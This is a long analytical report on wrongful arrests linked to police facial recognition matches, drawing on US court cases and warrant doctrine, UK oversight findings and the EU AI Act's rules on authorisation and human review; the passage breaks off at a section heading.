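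Lipps sued Fargo and its detective in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that the detective sought a warrant without corroborating the match, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police in neighbouring West Fargo held the licence for the Clearview software. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* reports that, according to the complaint, West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police say they took additional investigative steps "independent of AI" before seeking charges. Bank records eventually showed that Lipps had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the case on 24 December, after she had spent more than five months in custody.

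### Contrary evidence that officers explained away

In September 2023, a face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger showed the police officer strong contrary evidence, a driving licence with his photograph and a name different from the banned man's. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and confirm his identity by fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with staff at the state's motor vehicle department to get a false licence.

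The software had reportedly shown a 100% match, which may explain why the officer found a conspiracy more plausible than a mistake. In a deposition in January 2026, he accepted that the arrest should never have happened and that a match needed corroboration. Unlike in Dillon's case, the same person held the evidence and approved the arrest. Seeing all the evidence did not stop him from making the arrest, because he gave the match score more weight than the licence.

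The officer might have judged differently if he had known the system's record. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former guard swore that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false, while the casino's security director put the false positive rate at around 10%. The guard was relying on memory, and the two men may be measuring different things. Even a 10% rate would have given an officer reason to believe the licence.

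### The lead-only rule in England

English police work under the same rule. The College of Policing, their professional body, treats matches as "investigative leads only". According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, an operator checks the results of a Police National Database search before passing a match to the investigator.

Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury arrested after a facial recognition match for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home in Southampton. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Iain Gould, gives Choudhury's side of the case. The database photograph was more than four years old and came from an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury spent almost 10 hours in custody before officers came to interview him and, on seeing him, quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture of the suspect.

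The UK government knew that the database's algorithm made more false matches for some groups. Gould cites a test in which the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. A government document, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, expresses confidence that police training and procedures protect the public from this bias.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later found weaknesses in that training. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. A match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

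### How many wrongful arrests are known

The latest count, by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, is at least 16 wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States (Attack of the Fanboy, 29 September 2026). Yu and Wessler had named 14 people in April, and Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in July. Most of the people on the April list are Black, and line-ups tainted by a facial recognition search contributed to at least seven of those 14 arrests.

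It is unclear whether Garvie's figure includes the man whose Facebook pictures a sex offender used. It may also omit Alain Vizcay Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that his suit over a 2024 arrest in Kentucky survived a motion to dismiss in November. The detective's department in that case also had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

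The true number is almost certainly higher, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that police used the software. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 US investigations that used facial recognition and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Wessler says that some police deliberately avoid making notes about its use. Kimberlee Williams took years to learn how police came to suspect her, and her case became public almost five years after her arrest. If such delays are common, some arrests from 2025 will not become public until about 2030.

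People also have little reason to investigate a minor charge that prosecutors drop. The officer who arrested Killinger said he had made as many as hundreds of similar arrests. If 10% of the matches behind them were wrong and nobody caught the errors, 10 of every 100 arrests would be of innocent people. Those people would appear in the national count only if they, or someone acting for them, had found out and complained.

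### What police say the searches achieve

Police in several countries credit facial recognition with results they could not easily have got otherwise. The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes how South Wales Police identified a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation. The technology also helped London's Metropolitan Police find people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Home Office figures that Eurasia Review cites. These successes came from live systems, which scan passers-by for people whom police have already identified and put on a watchlist. An officer can check the person's identity on the spot. Most of the wrongful arrests above began with a search for the name of an unknown person, which is harder and has fewer safeguards.

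Western Australia Police reported that their live facial recognition trial scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. They gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned. About 4% of alerts were wrong, which is the more useful figure for an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

HMICFRS also considers searches of stored images valuable when police use them properly. They take seconds and reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. British police request more than 300,000 such searches a year, but Biometric Update reports that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. The United States appears to have no national count of these searches.

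Police in South Wales told Computer Weekly that their use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest. That may be true, but it is hard to check from outside. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, notes the inspectorate's finding that forces are not recording how they use the searches. The useful comparison is between known wrongful arrests and all arrests that relied on a match, but police do not publish the second number. Dividing by the 300,000 searches instead would make errors look extremely rare, partly because many searches lead to no arrest.

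## What judges are told when a warrant rests on an algorithm

In several of these cases, including Dillon's, a judge approved the arrest in advance. When police ask a US judge for a warrant, the judge usually reads only the affidavit. Nobody represents the suspect, who doesn't know about the request. Federal rules allow the judge to question the officer under oath, but a judge who reads that a detective "identified" someone has little reason to ask how.

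### How courts test a warrant

The main standard comes from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), which began with an anonymous letter to police in Bloomingdale, Illinois. The writer accused Lance and Sue Gates of dealing drugs, and predicted that she would drive to Florida and he would fly down and drive the car back loaded with drugs. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida and started driving north the next morning. The Supreme Court upheld the warrant and told judges to weigh the totality of the circumstances, meaning everything in the affidavit taken together, and to ask whether there is "a fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place. An informant's honesty and source of knowledge still matter, but strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

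The Court has never given a number for a fair probability. Crespo's *Probable Cause Pluralism* quotes the Court's view that a definition of probable cause is "not possible". That flexibility suits human tips, which judges have some experience weighing, but it helps less with a face match. In the earlier gallery example, a candidate had a 4% chance of being the culprit with one algorithm and 82% with another, and a detective could have called the candidate a match in either case.

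*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) provides a remedy when an officer has misled the judge. An Ohio appeal judge, Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, sets out how it works:

1. The defendant makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that probable cause depended on it.
2. The court holds a hearing, at which the defendant must prove that the officer lied or was reckless.
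3. The court strikes out the false material and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still amounts to probable cause.
4. If it does not, the warrant is void and prosecutors lose the evidence from the search.

An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead the judge, or recklessly ignored the risk that it would. The defendant must also show that the missing facts would have defeated probable cause. Dillon's lawyers at the ACLU argue that no reasonable magistrate who knew all the facts would have found probable cause.

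*Franks* doesn't cover honest mistakes. A detective who sincerely believes that a 93% similarity score means a 93% chance of guilt can swear to it in good faith and still misinform the judge. The defendant also has to discover what the officer left out, which is difficult if no report mentions the software.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier refused because she or he thought his Texas driving licence was fake. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face. Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal news site, gives a detailed account of the court's opinion, including what the detective, Ryan Kilmer, did next.

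Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software. It returned a police booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, but the record does not show why. The images in the court file show that Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed.

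In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the booking photograph with investigative tools and compared it with the video, and that the two men matched. He did not mention face recognition or his department's policy, which treated face matches as guidance that could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. (ID Tech puts the arrest in 2024, but Diario Judicial gives exact dates.) Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, was extradited to Kentucky and stayed in custody until he made bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

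Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the court to rule for him on the written pleadings, before either side had gathered evidence. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the Eastern District of Kentucky refused, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest. The exception, which resembles *Franks*, requires that the officer misled the judge knowingly or recklessly and that the rest of the complaint falls short of probable cause. Meredith found that only the reference to investigative tools and the claimed match linked Osorio to the bank; the rest of the complaint described the crime.

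Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, an appeal ruling that an officer's mere failure to verify information does not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith said the ruling didn't apply because nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the information came from an FBI file. He considered failing to check the FBI's work materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI's conclusion.

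Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violate a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier rulings already barred officers from using unreliable evidence and from obtaining warrants with reckless falsehoods. He added that the violation was obvious anyway, and imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each person he passes on the street. When the answer is favourable, the detective seeks a warrant and swears that he used investigative tools.

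Meredith's point in that comparison was about unquestioning trust. It would be unfair as a claim about accuracy, and he accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. But how much corroboration a match needs depends on the software's accuracy, which the opinion doesn't measure, at least as Diario Judicial and ID Tech report it.

At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still obtain immunity if the evidence shows that he did more work than the complaint alleges. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts. The case involves both a lack of corroboration and concealment, so it doesn't directly test what happens when a detective openly presents an uncorroborated match and a judge signs anyway. The ACLU of Minnesota cites one such warrant, issued in Indiana, that was based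 only on a detective's statement that he had "utilized the Clearview AI software to positively identify the female suspect".

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how a line-up makes an arrest easier to defend. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit in August 2025. The victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up after a face search. Levy called the arrest troubling, but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer wasn't immediately aware of any evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. The ACLU (2024) had argued in its brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

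Osorio's claim survived because he alleged that Kilmer hid something. *Franks* gives officers no reason to look for contrary evidence, and they have less to hide if they never look for it.

### State v. Tolbert

The face search in *State v. Tolbert* was one part of a larger investigation, so the case is harder than Osorio's. On 14 February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland, Ohio, recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man twice. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the picture was too unclear to identify him. The gunman ran towards 403 East 152nd Street.

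On 20 February, detectives watching live cameras saw a man with similar build, hair, clothing and walk leave that area and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence office that serves several police agencies. The centre searched for the face with Clearview's software, which returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

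Detective Michael Legg applied for a warrant the same day. He wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" based on the recovered surveillance video, and that the man was on parole to Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street. He did not mention face recognition, the photographs of other people, or the centre's disclaimer that such results are only leads. The judge signed the warrant, and police found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment.

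On 9 January 2025, the trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said that a red flag would have gone up if the affidavit had disclosed that the source itself admitted the information was unreliable. Prosecutors O'Malley, Knapp and Vacha certified in *Certification of Prosecuting Attorney Pursuant to Ohio Crim.R. 12(K)* that his order had destroyed any reasonable possibility of prosecuting Tolbert effectively.

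They appealed, and on 25 September 2025 the Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the order without deciding whether the warrant was lawful. Calabrese wrote that the trial judge had never ruled on whether the affidavit contained false or misleading statements, omissions or significant undisclosed inferences. The court sent the case back for him to do so. The trial court then asked both sides for proposed findings by 12 November 2025, and Tolbert waived his right to a speedy trial until July 2026. When News 5 Cleveland published *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* in 2026, his lawyer was still fighting the murder charge.

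Under *Franks*, a court considers what would be left of the affidavit without the false material. Without the whole paragraph about the identification, the affidavit would still describe a gunman running towards 403 East 152nd Street and a similar-looking man using its front entrance six days later. That might be enough to search some part of the building. But the affidavit does not mention that the front entrance opens directly into Apartment 1. Legg explained this only in a report dated the day after the judge signed the warrant.

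Disclosure might even have helped the police, because a man wrongly identified by Clearview would have been very unlikely to be on parole to the building that detectives were already watching. But Tolbert's lawyers argued that the state database report did not show Apartment 1 as his parole address, and that on the night of the murder the cameras showed the suspect entering and leaving 363 East 152nd Street, not 403.

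Even a perfect match would only have shown who went to the shop. The claim that the shopper was the gunman rested on his build, hair, clothing and walk. Legg's reference to "the recovered surveillance video" did not make this clear, so a judge could have thought the software had recognised the gunman in footage of the murder.

The disclaimer on the Fusion Center's report may discourage officers from telling judges about a search. It includes a request to verify results independently, but it also marks the information as for internal use only and states that the results are "not intended or permitted to be used as admissible evidence" in court or in any court filing. A cautious detective could read that as an instruction to leave the search out of an affidavit, even though the judge needs to know about it.

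### Software as an anonymous informant

The trial judge's comparison fits in one respect, since neither an anonymous caller nor a face search operator at another agency appears before the judge to explain how they know what they claim. If that were the only problem, police could do what they did in *Gates* and confirm enough of the tip to make the rest believable.

Checking facts about a suspect doesn't always produce evidence against him. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found a young man there in a plaid shirt, but the Supreme Court held that this did not justify searching him. Anyone could see his shirt, so describing it correctly did not show that the caller knew about the gun. Similarly, confirming that a matched man lives at the address on his driving licence does not show that he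 committed the crime. His resemblance to the culprit isn't independent confirmation either, since the software chose him because of it.

The comparison is too harsh on the software in another way, because testers can measure an algorithm's errors but not an anonymous caller's. Treating every search result like a tip from an unknown informant would also ignore the difference between a strong match on a good photograph and a weak one on a blurred still. But treating it like a tip from a known informant with a good record would be justified only if someone had kept a record of the algorithm's accuracy.

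### Software as a drug-detection dog

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a detector that had been tested but could be wrong, a drug-detection dog named Aldo. Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. Wheetley later stopped Harris again while Harris was on bail. Aldo signalled at the same door, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

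The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule from Florida's highest court that required prosecutors to produce detailed evidence of a dog's reliability, including its record in the field. If a bona fide organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court may presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause to search. A court may also presume this if the dog recently and successfully completed training that tested its ability, which mattered because Aldo's certification had expired. The defence may contest the presumption by cross-examining the officer or calling its own witnesses.

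Prosecutors could argue that good results in NIST's tests deserve the same presumption. Those tests are far larger than a dog's certification, but they cover only the algorithm, whereas a dog is usually certified together with its handler. The equivalent for a face search would be a test of the department's own software and analysts, using stills as poor as the ones they normally receive.

The base rate also differs. Suppose a dog signals at 90% of cars containing drugs and 5% of those without, and one in 10 of the cars it sniffs contains drugs. Out of 100 cars, it signals at nine with drugs and 4.5 without, so an alert is right about 67% of the time. The weaker software in the gallery example had a false match rate of one in a million, 50,000 times lower than the dog's false alert rate. Its candidates still had only a 4% chance of being the culprit, because it searched 10 million people.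 A judge who applied *Harris* to the two test results without considering the base rate would wrongly trust the software over the dog.

*Harris* gave two reasons for not relying heavily on a dog's field record. Officers rarely learn about the drugs a dog missed, and a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that someone had recently removed. The first reason also applies to face searches, but the second mostly doesn't, because a matched person with a solid alibi is the wrong person. Field records of false matches, if police kept them, would therefore be more informative than records of dogs' false alerts.

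The little evidence available is alarming but hard to interpret. Biometric Update reports that a former casino guard in Killinger's case swore that there were as many as a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, ran 975 searches for 158 agencies in almost six months, but officials would not name the agencies, according to News 5 Cleveland. A judge who wanted the error rate would have to trace the outcome of each search.

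The Court also allowed the defence to show that a handler had cued the dog, consciously or not. Face search operators have many chances to influence a result. In an expert affidavit for another case, Garvie lists steps that include choosing the probe image, choosing the database and editing the image before the search. *The Two Secrets of Facial Recognition Technology*, in the Daily Journal, explains that when an officer writes that a photograph "matched", the officer may have altered it until it looked right before the software compared it.

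A subtler problem is that repeated searches raise the chance of a false match. The police chief of Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb whose officers ran 1,377 searches in 2025, told News 5 Cleveland that they might submit several photographs to get a usable result. This makes sense if the first still is blurred. But suppose that each still of a culprit who isn't in the gallery has a 10% chance of returning a stranger above the threshold. If the errors were independent, four stills would give about a 34% chance of at least one false match. Stills from the same camera often share faults, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a judge who hears only about the search that returned a match would still underestimate the risk.

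Cross-examination is the biggest difference. In *Harris*, the defence cross-examined the handler. Tolbert asked for both a *Franks* hearing and a hearing on whether face recognition evidence was reliable enough to admit. The court held only the *Franks* hearing, after prosecutors said they didn't intend to use such evidence at trial. By then, the face recognition search had already helped police obtain the warrant.

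A suppression hearing also comes after the search or arrest, and only if prosecutors continue with the case. Dillon's and Osorio's charges were dropped, so neither man needed one. The judge who signed each man's warrant was the only court official who could have stopped the arrest, and had neither cross-examination nor test records to rely on.

### Gunshot-detection alerts

Courts have more experience with alerts from ShotSpotter, a system that many US police departments have used to detect gunfire. Its microphones locate loud sounds, software classifies them, and a human reviewer decides whether to alert police. The leading cases concern street stops, which require only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause.

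In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, received ShotSpotter alerts and emergency calls about gunfire. An officer reached the street about five and a half minutes after the first shots and stopped the only car leaving it. The Seventh Circuit upheld the stop 2–1. The majority questioned whether a single alert alone would have been enough, but it also relied on the calls, the officer's quick arrival and the lack of other traffic. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man whom officers found near the location of an alert about a minute after it came in. He was the only person they saw, and he quickened his pace and reached towards his side when he noticed them.

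In both cases the courts treated the alert as evidence that someone had fired a gun, and looked for other facts connecting a particular person to the shooting. A face match supplies a name, which makes it easier to overlook a lack of other facts connecting that person to the crime.

The reliability figures raise the same questions as a dog's record. The company behind ShotSpotter has advertised 97% accuracy, a figure that depends on police customers to report the system's errors. A 2021 review of about 50,000 alerts by Chicago's Office of Inspector General found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of them. Neither number is the chance that an alert was right, because police don't report every error and a gunman may leave no evidence.

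### State laws on face matches and warrants

State laws on face recognition mostly address what a match can prove or when police may run a search. A sample police policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which cites the state's face recognition statute, provides that a search does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Maryland's 2024 law requires independently obtained evidence in addition to a match. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

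Virginia goes further and forbids officers to include a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause. This stops a judge from giving the match too much weight, but it can also hide how the police came to suspect someone. If a match leads to a line-up and the witness picks the matched man, an officer can comply by reporting only the line-up, and the judge has no reason to suspect that it may have been tainted. A rule that barred the match as proof but required officers to disclose that it prompted their suspicion would avoid this.

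Massachusetts generally requires a court order before a face search, and Montana requires a warrant. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) also proposes regulating the technology through warrants for the search itself. Such laws make it harder to hide that a search took place. But the judge who permits a search cannot yet know what it will return, and a different judge, who may receive the later request to arrest someone, still needs to see the result.

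### What the affidavit would need to contain

Naming the software isn't enough, as the Indiana warrant shows. To tell a sound match from an unsound one, a judge would need the affidavit to include:

- which recording the probe image came from, and what connects the person in it to the crime;
- the original still beside the returned photograph, with any edits and unsuccessful searches;
- the figures needed to interpret the score, such as the size of the gallery and the other candidates' scores;
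- which evidence came from outside the search, and which depended on it, such as a line-up;
- the contrary evidence, including any checks that failed to connect the suspect to the crime.

The side-by-side photographs would probably have been enough to raise doubts about Osorio. They would have been no help with Tolbert, since the doubt there concerned the step from the shop to the shooting. Legg could have written something like this:

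> An analyst used Clearview AI to search stills from the shop's video, not from video of the shooting. The search returned eight photographs, two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert. We believe the shopper is the gunman because of his build, hair, clothing and walk. We believe Tolbert is on parole to Apartment 1, but the state database report does not show that address.

The last sentence assumes that Tolbert's lawyers are right about the database. If they are also right about the footage, a complete account would mention 363 East 152nd Street too. In *Gates*, the Supreme Court wanted judges to make practical decisions and did not expect police to write like lawyers. A paragraph like this would take a detective a few minutes. A judge could still reasonably have signed the warrant, or asked Legg to resolve the address first.

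## European rules on authorising and checking biometric identification

In the American cases, judges became involved only after the software had produced a name. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires police to go to a judge or similar authority earlier, in some cases before they use the software. An authority consulted before a search can stop it if it is poorly justified, but cannot assess any match the search later produces.

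The AI Act has separate rules for live systems and for searches of recordings. Both are forms of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definitions. Identification is "real-time" if the capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. Short delays still count as real-time, so police can't avoid the stricter rules for live systems by waiting a few minutes.

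### Live identification in public places

Article 5 bans police from using live identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for three purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text. The use must be strictly necessary for one of the following:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
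- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence on the Act's list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police may then use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. They could not, for example, scan a shopping street for everyone with an unpaid fine. Police can also rely on the exceptions only if their own country has chosen to allow them by law.

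Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds the police. The authority may approve a request only if it is satisfied, from "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that police have limited the time, place and people covered to what is strictly necessary. It must weigh the harm that would follow without the system against the consequences for everyone the system affects, including passers-by. Police must also have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database.

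In an emergency, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, ai-act-law.eu's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, limits this to situations that make it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results. Article 5 sets no deadline for the authority's decision. It also doesn't address what happens to someone police have arrested in the meantime because of an alert.

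Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. This resembles the American rule that a match is only a lead, and has the same weakness, because Article 5 does not specify what further evidence is enough. An officer's own comparison of the two photographs might count, though it adds little.

### Searches of recorded footage

The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the rule for recordings, which doesn't yet apply. Paragraph 10 requires police to request authorisation before a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence, or within 48 hours at the latest. They can ask a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Unlike Article 5, this paragraph does not require the administrative authority to be independent, and it sets no standard for the evidence that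 authority must see.

Police don't need authorisation to identify a possible suspect for the first time, as long as they rely on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". This exception probably covers the kind of search that led to the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Robert Dillon. In both cases police had pictures of an unknown man at the scene and wanted to know who he was. The authorisation rule is meant for cases in which police already have a suspect and want to find him in, for example, a month of recordings from a railway station.

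The rule makes sense as a privacy protection, since such a search can reveal where someone went and whom they met. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces an explanatory passage under which police should limit searches to particular people, places and times, and to a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. But the risk of arresting the wrong person is greatest when police start without a suspect, and the exception leaves those searches to the police.

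Governments have a practical argument for the exception. British police request about 820 searches of stored images a day, and judges would have little time for each if they had to approve that many. Before an initial identification, a judge could check only whether the person in the picture was connected to the crime. That check could still matter in a case like Tolbert, where only a similar appearance and walk linked the man in the searched stills to the gunman. A European defence lawyer could argue that such a likeness is not a verifiable fact "directly linked" to the murder, so the search needed authorisation.

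Article 26 also bans adverse decisions based solely on the output of such a search, and untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. Police must document each use in the case file and send regulators annual reports, which may leave out sensitive operational data.

### What the authority approves and what it sees

Both rules require authorisation for the use of a system. Neither requires the same authority to approve the arrest that may follow.

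Suppose police believe that a man wanted for murder will pass through a railway station on Friday. On Tuesday they ask a judge to authorise live identification there from noon to six. The judge can see the intelligence about his journey, the photograph police will use to search for him, and the proposed hours and place, and she can refuse if the intelligence is weak. On Friday afternoon the system alerts officers to a man on the platform. The judge doesn't know his match score or how clear the camera's image was. If he shows an identity card with a different name, only the officers in front of him see it. Although the judge could assess the evidence for the deployment, she can't veto the arrest unless national law requires a separate warrant.

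A judge could reduce the risk in advance by asking for the software's error rates, including false alerts, at the chosen threshold. Article 5 requires her to consider how probable and how serious the consequences for people's rights would be, which is a good reason to ask, but it does not expressly oblige police to supply the rates.

### Human oversight of a match

The people best placed to catch a false match are those who see it. Article 14 covers them, in a part of the Act that applies to "high-risk" systems, including remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists what a system must enable its human overseers to do:

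- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

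Article 14's duties about understanding the system and interpreting its output are meant to help overseers make an informed decision about whether to override it. But the article is mainly about the system, and much of the evidence against a match comes from outside it. Correct interpretation arguably requires showing overseers the other candidates and their scores, though the article doesn't mention them. It does not require anyone to show them a licence-plate search that failed to place the suspect near the crime. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

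The Act also bars anyone from acting on a biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to an explanatory passage in the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic entries in the system's logs may be enough to record their checks.

The benefit of a second person depends on how independent the two checks are. The untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment accepted about 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such people judged independently, both would accept only about 4% of those false matches, but they would also both accept only 45% of the true matches, compared with 67% for one reviewer. In practice the two would look at the same pair of photographs, and a lookalike who fools one is more likely to fool the other,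 especially if the second reviewer can see the first verdict in the log.

The two-person check does not apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption is not automatic, but a national parliament can grant it to the users with the power to arrest people. The case for an exemption is reasonable in an emergency, such as a suspected bomber in a station, but much weaker for a search of old footage, when a detective could wait an hour for a colleague.

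### Accuracy information

Article 13 requires the system's provider to give the organisation using it instructions that state the accuracy to expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. For face recognition, that could mean a false match rate for older women and a minimum image size.

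This would have helped in several of the American cases, because a detective could have checked whether a frame was too poor to search. But the provider may not know which gallery a police force will search, and it can't know the chance that the culprit is in it, so police would have to add that information themselves.

The information required by Article 13 goes to the police force, but nothing in Article 13 requires the force to pass it on to the officer on the platform or the judge who authorised the search. Article 14 partly addresses this for the officer, since people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, but the judge would have to ask for the information.

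### Passenger data and the need for reasons

The EU's Court of Justice considered what a human reviewer needs in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the collection of airline passenger records, which include itineraries and payment methods. Under an EU directive, software compares the records with police databases and with pre-determined criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists or serious criminals. A person must review each match individually before anyone acts on it.

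The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated comparison were wrong matches. Without this review, investigators would have received at least five wrongly matched people for each correct match. The figure depends on the reviewers' judgements, so it does not include any wrong matches they missed.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that because AI is opaque, it could be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

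A reviewer can test a match if they know the criteria behind it. Suppose the software flags a woman because she paid cash for a one-way ticket and changed her route twice. The reviewer may find that she was travelling to a funeral and that the airline had cancelled her first two flights. If the software gives only a risk score, the reviewer doesn't know which facts to check.

The argument is weaker for face recognition. A reviewer can discover that a man was at work in another city without knowing why the software matched his face. A prediction that someone may be involved in serious crime is harder to disprove, so the reasons behind it matter more. The ruling on self-learning systems applies directly only to passenger records, and it is less clear how it applies to a model that stops learning before use. The concern about opacity, however, applies to both kinds of model.

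The Court also required governments to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria. This goes further than banning decisions based solely on a machine's output, since an officer could satisfy such a ban by signing a form. The Court held that a court reviewing a decision must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for it, including the criteria and how the programs apply them.

### Scores that count as decisions

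The Court of Justice has also considered when a score itself counts as a decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that EU limits on automated decisions didn't apply to the score because the lender had made the decision.

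The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was concerned that otherwise nobody would answer for the decision, because the agency would deny having made it and the bank couldn't explain the score.

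Something similar can happen when an intelligence centre runs a face search and a detective in another agency seeks the warrant. If detectives arrest almost everyone the centre names, one could argue from *SCHUFA* that the match is effectively the decision. But in that case the Court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover police investigations. A separate directive on police data similarly bans decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the law authorises them with safeguards. It is unclear whether the Court would extend *SCHUFA* to that directive.

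The test also does not measure whether reviewers have an informed veto, since they may follow nearly every recommendation after checking them and finding them sound.

### Which duties apply now

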